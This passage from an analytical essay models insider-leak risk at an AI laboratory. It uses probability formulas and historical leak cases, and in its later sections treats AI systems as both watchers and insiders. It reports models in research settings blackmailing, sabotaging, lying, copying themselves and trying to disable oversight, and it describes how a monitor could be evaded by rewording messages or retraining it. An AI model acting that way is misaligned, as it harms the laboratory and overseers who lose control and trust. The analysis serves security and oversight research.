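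A company only a few months ahead of its rivals may therefore be rational to put speed first, at least if it considers only its own position in the race. The formula leaves out the harm that leaks to a hostile state could do to the public. For a monopolist with a lead of several years, the same 10% slowdown could be well worth accepting. However, a laboratory that waited for such a lead might already have leaked many of the methods behind it, and it would have to impose strict controls on people who had joined a much more open company.

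### What money can offset

A rich laboratory can reduce some of these problems by spending money. Higher pay would keep employees who find monitoring unpleasant but tolerable, probably the majority if the average effects in the meta-analyses are a fair guide. The laboratory could hire more analysts, so that someone with a false alarm waits hours instead of weeks for an answer. It could also pay for independent lawyers for every employee it investigates, so that nobody has to go into debt to prove their innocence.

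A laboratory can also make up for part of the lost speed by spending more on computing power. At the historical rate of improvement in AI algorithms, a laboratory that fell 1.2 months behind would need about 11% more computing power to do equally well. That is expensive, but a leading company could afford it if it could get the chips.

Higher pay does less to keep people who care mainly about the work. Domenici told the Senate that the weapons laboratories already paid fairly well and that scientists would stay if they liked their work. He thought a limit of one trip a year would put off young researchers who wanted to attend conferences and share ideas. A laboratory may likewise put off AI researchers if it forbids them to publish or to discuss problems with friends at other companies. A raise also can't give a foreign employee access to a model if the government has prohibited that access.

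Replacing people who leave is mostly a matter of money, but they take what they know with them. The laboratory could pay them to wait before joining a rival, where the law allows this, and some secrets would lose their value in the meantime. The payment would not stop a former employee who was already talking to a foreign intelligence service.

Lost trust is probably the hardest harm to repair, because employees choose whether to tell security officials about a mistake or a colleague's odd behavior. One Los Alamos employee said that a year earlier they would have tried to work with the security staff, but that they were now too scared to talk to anyone. A bonus for reporting might bring in more tips, but it would also give employees a reason to accuse one another.

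## Whether a very small staff could be watched closely enough

Monitoring would cost less and upset fewer people if a laboratory had far fewer employees. Suppose AI takes over nearly all the research at the laboratory with 3,000 employees, leaving 50 people to choose its direction, check the results and hold authority over the systems. People who check research usually learn a good deal about it, so assume that each of the 50 knows something a rival or a foreign state would want. That assumption could fail if the AI made every discovery and nobody learned how it worked.

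The laboratory could watch 50 employees much more closely than 3,000, which would make a leak much less likely. Surveillance alone would probably still not be enough for a monopolist, because its opponents would also have only 50 people to study, and any of those employees could pass on a training method in a conversation that no system records.

### The chance of a successful leak

The earlier calculation gave each person a yearly chance $p$ of causing a serious leak. To separate what staff do from what the laboratory does about it, let $a$ be the number of attempted leaks per person per year, counting careless disclosures as attempts, and $s$ the share that the laboratory stops in time. When $a$ is small, a person's chance of leaking successfully in a given year is about $a(1-s)$, which takes the place of $p$. With $N$ people over $T$ years, the chance of at least one successful leak is

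$$1-\bigl(1-a(1-s)\bigr)^{NT}.$$

Suppose there is one attempt a year for every 500 people ($a = 0.002$) and the laboratory stops nine in ten. Over ten years, a staff of 3,000 would make about 60 attempts, of which about six would succeed. A staff of 50 would make one attempt on average in the same period, with a one in ten chance of success.

| Staff | Attempts per person per year | Share stopped in time | Chance of a successful leak in ten years |
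|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.002 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 0.002 | 90% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.002 | 50% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 90% | 63% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 99% | 9.5% |

The inputs are illustrative. The fourth row shows the effect if rivals concentrate on the few people left and attempts rise tenfold. To keep the ten-year risk at 5%, the laboratory would have to stop about 95% of attempts at the lower rate of attempts and 99.5% at the higher one.

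### Evidence for the inputs

Taylor and Snow (2010) estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with classified access ever commit treason. The lower rate in the table is 200 times that, and it is an annual rate. However, nobody can count the traitors who escaped notice, and the estimate leaves out careless talk, leaks to the press and theft for a rival company.

Counting careless leaks gives a much higher rate. The Manhattan Project's security staff conducted 400,000 background investigations, according to the U.S. Army's *CIC Detachment Ensures Success of Manhattan Project*. If everyone they vetted joined the project, its 1,500 leak cases amount to one per 270 people over two or three years. That is close to the table's lower rate, though most of the leaks probably did little harm. The roughly 100 suspected espionage cases amount to one per 4,000 people.

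Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated the rate of successful leaks, $a(1-s)$, from three exposed scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal came out, and used high estimates of how many people knew. The estimated rates range from about 4 to 245 leaks per million person-years. For 50 people over ten years, the risk of exposure is between 0.2% and 11.5%. If the acceptable risk over a decade is 5%, about 1,250 people could share a secret at the low rate, but only about 20 at the high rate.

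These rates may not apply to leaks of a training method. The scandals involved wrongdoing, which gave people a reason to speak out, and Grimes acknowledges that using only exposed cases could make the rates too high. But the rates could also be too low, because nobody was offering millions of dollars for the secrets, and a quiet sale to a foreign state would never have become a public scandal.

The evidence on $s$ is discouraging. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, found that three-quarters of the 67 known offenders since 1990 passed on information, while the authorities intercepted the rest beforehand. With $s$ at 25% and the lower rate of attempts, the ten-year risk for 50 people would be about 53%. The true share could be lower, since uncaught spies presumably succeeded, or higher, since governments sometimes remove a suspect quietly. The MIT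 Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes a Soviet source whom the US government took off classified work years before the public knew of any atomic spy. Most of Herbig's cases predate current AI monitoring.

A laboratory may also overestimate its own value of $s$, as the Manhattan Project's officials did while Klaus Fuchs was still undetected.

There is no direct evidence for the tenfold rise in attempts, but the reason attempts would increase is clear. SL5 is meant to withstand an operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion. Such an operation could assign a third of an operative and about $330,000 to each of 3,000 employees, or 20 operatives and $20 million to each of 50. An attacker needs only one source and could spend $20 million on a single person whatever the size of the staff, but with only 50 targets it could study all of them for debts, grievances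 and threatened relatives before choosing whom to approach.

### What becomes easier with 50 people

Analysts at a laboratory with 50 employees could review every person's activity every day, so nobody would escape attention just by having a low score. Google's trial of Facade, which allowed audits of only about 0.01% of the staff each day, missed most of the volunteer insiders.

AI could also read far more about each person. At the earlier estimate of up to $500 per employee per year, reading everyone's messages thoroughly would cost at most $25,000 a year. The laboratory could afford to spend a hundred times as much, for example to check each message against the project's full history and transcribe every conversation in the building.

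A laboratory with a very small staff could also pay its people extremely well. A payroll of $500 million would pay 50 people $10 million each, or 3,000 people about $167,000 each. The laboratory could choose the 50 from a much larger group it had known for years, which should exclude some of the people most likely to leak.

False alarms would become manageable, but a flag would be no more likely to be correct. If the share of leakers, $b$, stays the same, the number of staff cancels out of the formula for precision:

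$$\frac{Nbr}{Nbr+N(1-b)f}=\frac{br}{br+(1-b)f}.$$

In the earlier example, one person in 1,000 was a leaker, and the software flagged 90% of leakers and 1% of innocent people. Out of 3,000 people, it flagged 2.7 leakers and 30 innocent people. Out of 50, it would flag an average of 0.045 leakers and 0.5 innocent people. Precision, the share of flagged people who are leakers, is 8% in both cases.

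If the 1% error rate applies each day, a staff of 50 would produce about 125 false alarms in a working year, compared with 7,500 for the larger staff. Investigating each alarm for two days would occupy one analyst instead of 60. Such careful follow-up could make the final judgment much more accurate than the software's first flag. But each innocent employee would still trigger two or three alarms a year, and would probably notice some of the inquiries.

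Precision would rise if rivals' attention increased the share of staff who leak. With one leaker per 100 people, it would be about 48%, but only because leakers would be ten times as common.

### What becomes harder

Each member of a small staff needs broad access. When 3,000 people run a laboratory, most can do their jobs knowing only a small part of its secrets. If 50 people supervise everything, each must cover many projects and fill in for absent colleagues. The average leaker would therefore have more to give away, and activity that once looked suspicious, such as opening files from several projects, would become routine.

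With a very small staff, user-behavior analytics software would also be comparing each person with fewer colleagues. Its estimate of how much activity normally varies among people doing similar work would typically be off by nearly half if there were only three of them, compared with about 10% if there were 50. The software would therefore raise more false alarms or miss more leaks, and people would have to monitor staff more closely to compensate.

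Leaks would be hardest to trace to one person where everyone knows the same things. In the earlier example, comparing three access lists reduced 3,000 suspects to nine. If all 50 people had access to all three facts, the same comparison would leave all 50 as suspects.

In 2022, Politico published the US Supreme Court's draft decision overturning the right to abortion. Only 82 employees, besides the Justices, had access to the draft (U.S. Supreme Court, 2023). Investigators interviewed 97 staff members, examined court laptops and phones, searched the logs of 46 local printers, and checked for fingerprints and contacts with reporters. They still could not identify anyone as more likely than not to be the source, or rule out that someone had left a copy in a public place.

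The Court's computer records were poor, and many printers kept only short logs. A laboratory would have better records, and marked copies might have shown which copy was leaked. But if 50 people had all read a training method for good reasons and one of them later explained it from memory, logs and marks would not show which person it was. Surveillance would also deter employees less if they realized this, because they would have less reason to fear punishment.

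Former employees could pose a greater risk than current ones. If five of the 50 employees leave each year and the laboratory replaces them, former employees will account for about 250 person-years over ten years, during which the laboratory can hardly watch them. Suppose they attempt leaks at the lower rate in the table and the laboratory stops none of them. The ten-year risk then rises from 9.5% to about 45% if their knowledge stays valuable throughout, or to about 24% if it loses its value after two years.

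Cutting the staff from 3,000 to 50 would create 2,950 former employees. If they knew serious secrets that stayed valuable for a year and attempted leaks at the same rate, a successful leak in that year would be almost certain. If AI made their knowledge obsolete within a month, the chance would be about 39%. Shrinking the staff also can't undo the risk from the years when it was large. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error that had made the chance of exposure appear to fall as a group shrank. In the corrected model, the chance keeps rising as the group shrinks, but more slowly.

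### Leaders and security staff

An internal investigation can go badly wrong when the leaker is in charge of it, as happened at Trenchant, a company that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, who stole code from the company, had "super user" access to its secure network, so he could see all activity and logs. Trenchant promoted him to general manager in October 2024. That month the FBI warned the company that some of its code had reached a foreign broker, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Williams oversaw the internal investigation, which led the company to fire one of his subordinates.

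The former general manager of a U.S. defense contractor stole at least eight software components between April 2022 and August 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he kept dealing with the broker even after the FBI had interviewed him. The contractor's network had no internet connection, but he could copy files to a phone or an external drive.

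High pay did not prevent the thefts. Zero Day reports that Williams earned more than $775,000 in 2024, and over $2.25 million while he was stealing. His contracts with the broker promised up to $4 million more. Prosecutors blamed a taste for luxury, while he described depression, burnout and financial pressure. The case is a reason not to rely on good pay to prevent theft, though one case can't show that it never helps.

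One safeguard is to bar anyone who had access to a stolen secret from overseeing the investigation. At Trenchant, this would have excluded Williams. In a laboratory where all 50 people know the secret, it would exclude everyone, so the investigators would have to come from outside. They would then become insiders too, because they would need to learn enough about the secret to recognize it.

Leaders may also exempt themselves from the rules. The Supreme Court's investigators asked each employee they interviewed to swear under penalty of perjury that they had not disclosed the draft, but did not ask the Justices to do so. In *Statement from Marshal Gail A. Curley* (2023), Curley explained that the Justices had cooperated and that no credible lead implicated them or their spouses. That judgment may have been reasonable, but Curley was an officer of the Court investigating the people who ran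 it. In November 2024, Chief Justice John Roberts began asking employees to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to a New York Times report summarized by SCOTUSblog.

Exemptions are much more dangerous in a small organization. If a laboratory of 50 monitored 45 people as before but couldn't stop any attempts by the other five, the ten-year risk would rise from 9.5% to about 17%. The exempt five would probably also be the leaders and security officers with the broadest access. Nathan Laatsch, who worked in his agency's Insider Threat Division, knew which kinds of copying its computers would record.

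The laboratory could have a second team watch the first, and could send records of its leaders' actions to an outside body that they can't dismiss. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI don't fill this role, because they don't investigate executives. With an outside body, more people would also know secrets, unless it received only access records and not the files themselves.

### AI systems as watchers and as insiders

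AI monitoring seems to be one way to watch a very small staff closely enough. AI systems could read everything about everyone, including the leaders and the security team, without revealing the secrets to another human. Nobody could bribe these systems with money or coerce them by threatening a relative. But the laboratory would have to trust an AI system with all the secrets it was trying to protect.

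In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a June 2026 memorandum from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue that AI models in sensitive government work are insiders. Models now run on classified networks, so they already have access. In research settings, models have shown early forms of blackmail, sabotage, reporting information to outsiders and copying themselves elsewhere. Some also secretly gained access to restricted tools, lied, or tried to disable oversight.

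The memorandum says that models that behave this way in tests designed to provoke it won't necessarily do so in normal use. But OpenAI later brought in METR to investigate an attack by its own AI agents, so a laboratory could not treat the risk as hypothetical.

Existing insider programs may not cover AI models, because most of the official definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the conditions it will work in and monitoring it continuously, with the ability to block harmful actions. They also want further controls in case a model evades both. Thiergart and colleagues also treat misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended) as a distinct insider threat. They expect their defenses against states to help, but their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI.

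According to Pistillo and colleagues, the risk from AI models can be "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That comparison is useful for thinking about access, but less useful for thinking about monitoring. A laboratory can run a model through thousands of staged leaks and examine every answer, which it could never do with an employee. However, copies of a model share its weaknesses, so a trick that fools one AI watcher will probably fool all its copies, whereas someone who corrupts one human guard still has to get past the others.

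The remaining staff would be unusually good at finding ways to evade an AI monitor, because supervising AI would be their job. An employee who could privately run a copy of the monitoring model could reword a message until it raised no alert. A leader who controlled the model's training could train it to ignore the leaders. The laboratory would need to keep the model's weights and instructions away from the people it monitors, and have a separately trained model check its decisions.

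A laboratory with 50 employees might therefore have far more than 50 insiders. If it ran 10,000 AI agents with access to serious secrets, and each had a one in a million chance per year of leaking them, the ten-year risk from the agents alone would be about 9.5%, the same as the risk from the 50 people in the table's second row. Agents built on the same model would not leak independently of one another, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

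An AI watcher might also detect leaders misusing the laboratory's systems. If it reported this to a regulator, the monopolist would regard the report as a leak, but it could be the only warning the public received. A watcher that could alert only the security team would protect secrets better, but it would be useless against leaders who control that team. Designers would have to decide in advance who outside the company, if anyone, an AI watcher could alert.

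### Giving people less to leak

Limiting what people know often reduces the risk of a leak more than watching them does. If only ten of the 50 staff knew the serious secrets, the ten-year risk would fall from 9.5% to about 2%. The laboratory would have to stop 98% of attempts, up from 90%, to achieve the same reduction by monitoring all 50.

Limits on access are also easier to verify than monitoring. A laboratory can check who has permission to open a file, but it can't see how many real leaks its monitoring would stop. To be 95% confident that its monitoring stopped at least 98% of attempts, it would have to stop 149 staged leaks in a row, about three for each employee. Even then, the result would apply only to leaks like the staged ones. The Supreme Court's investigators, who had failed to find the leaker, also recommended giving sensitive documents to fewer people and controlling paper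 copies more tightly.

Physical limits can protect model weights no matter who turns out to be disloyal. Besides slowing the connection out of the Weight Enclave, Thiergart and colleagues require larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. They also ban interactive coding inside the enclave, so nobody can improvise a way to extract the model. A corrupt employee could still try to steal the media, but that is much harder to hide than an ordinary file transfer.

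Training methods are harder to keep secret because people have to understand them to supervise the research. The laboratory could divide its methods among five groups of ten people. The chance that something leaked would stay at 9.5%, but a single leaker would reveal only about a fifth of the secrets. The laboratory could go further and restrict the methods to its AI systems, so that staff saw only test results.

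Hiding training methods from the staff would leave them very little to leak, but it would also make them much worse at their jobs. Someone who can't see how a model was trained will struggle to notice that an AI doing the research has sabotaged the training or hidden a flaw in the model. The laboratory would reduce the risk of a human leak but increase the risk of losing control of its AI. A reasonable compromise might be to let a few people examine each method in detail while the others see only what they need, though those few would then need the closest watching.

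### How far into private life

A laboratory that still needed people to know valuable methods would have to worry about what they said at home, on holiday and among friends. During the Manhattan Project, security agents served as bodyguards to the top scientists and worked undercover near the project's sites to listen for rumors, according to the U.S. Army. A laboratory could afford bodyguards for 50 people, who might welcome protection from kidnapping or blackmail. The guards would also see whom each person met, though they might not hear the conversations.

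Employees' partners would be harder to control. Some Supreme Court employees admitted telling their spouse or partner about the draft decision, and some thought they were allowed to share confidential details of their work at home. If 40 of the laboratory's 50 remaining staff each told a partner, 40 people the laboratory did not employ would also know something secret. Recording conversations at home could detect some of these disclosures, but in California every partner and guest would have to consent.

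People sometimes accept serious intrusions. Every Supreme Court employee investigators asked for personal phone records handed them over. Everyone also agreed to an interview, but the investigators had warned them that they could lose their jobs for refusing to answer questions. That was a single investigation, whereas a monopolist might need similar cooperation for ten years.

The Manhattan Project could appeal to a shared cause. The project's official history, which FAS quotes, attributed secrecy largely to "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and the advantage of surprise. A company protecting its profits could not count on such feelings, though a government might if staff believed a leak would endanger their country. Very high pay could persuade staff to accept more intrusion for a while, but after a few years at $10 million a year they could easily afford to leave.

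No study shows at what point AI researchers would refuse the work, but the model can be used to estimate how many resignations would cancel the benefit of intrusive monitoring. If such monitoring raised the share of attempts that the laboratory stops from 90% to 95%, it would prevent an average of 0.05 successful leaks among 50 people over ten years, at the lower rate of attempts. Each person who resigned in protest at the start, and whom the laboratory then replaced, would add an average of about 0.02 leaks if the laboratory could no longer stop that person from leaking and their knowledge stayed valuable. Three resignations would then cancel the benefit, or 13 if the knowledge lost its value after two years.
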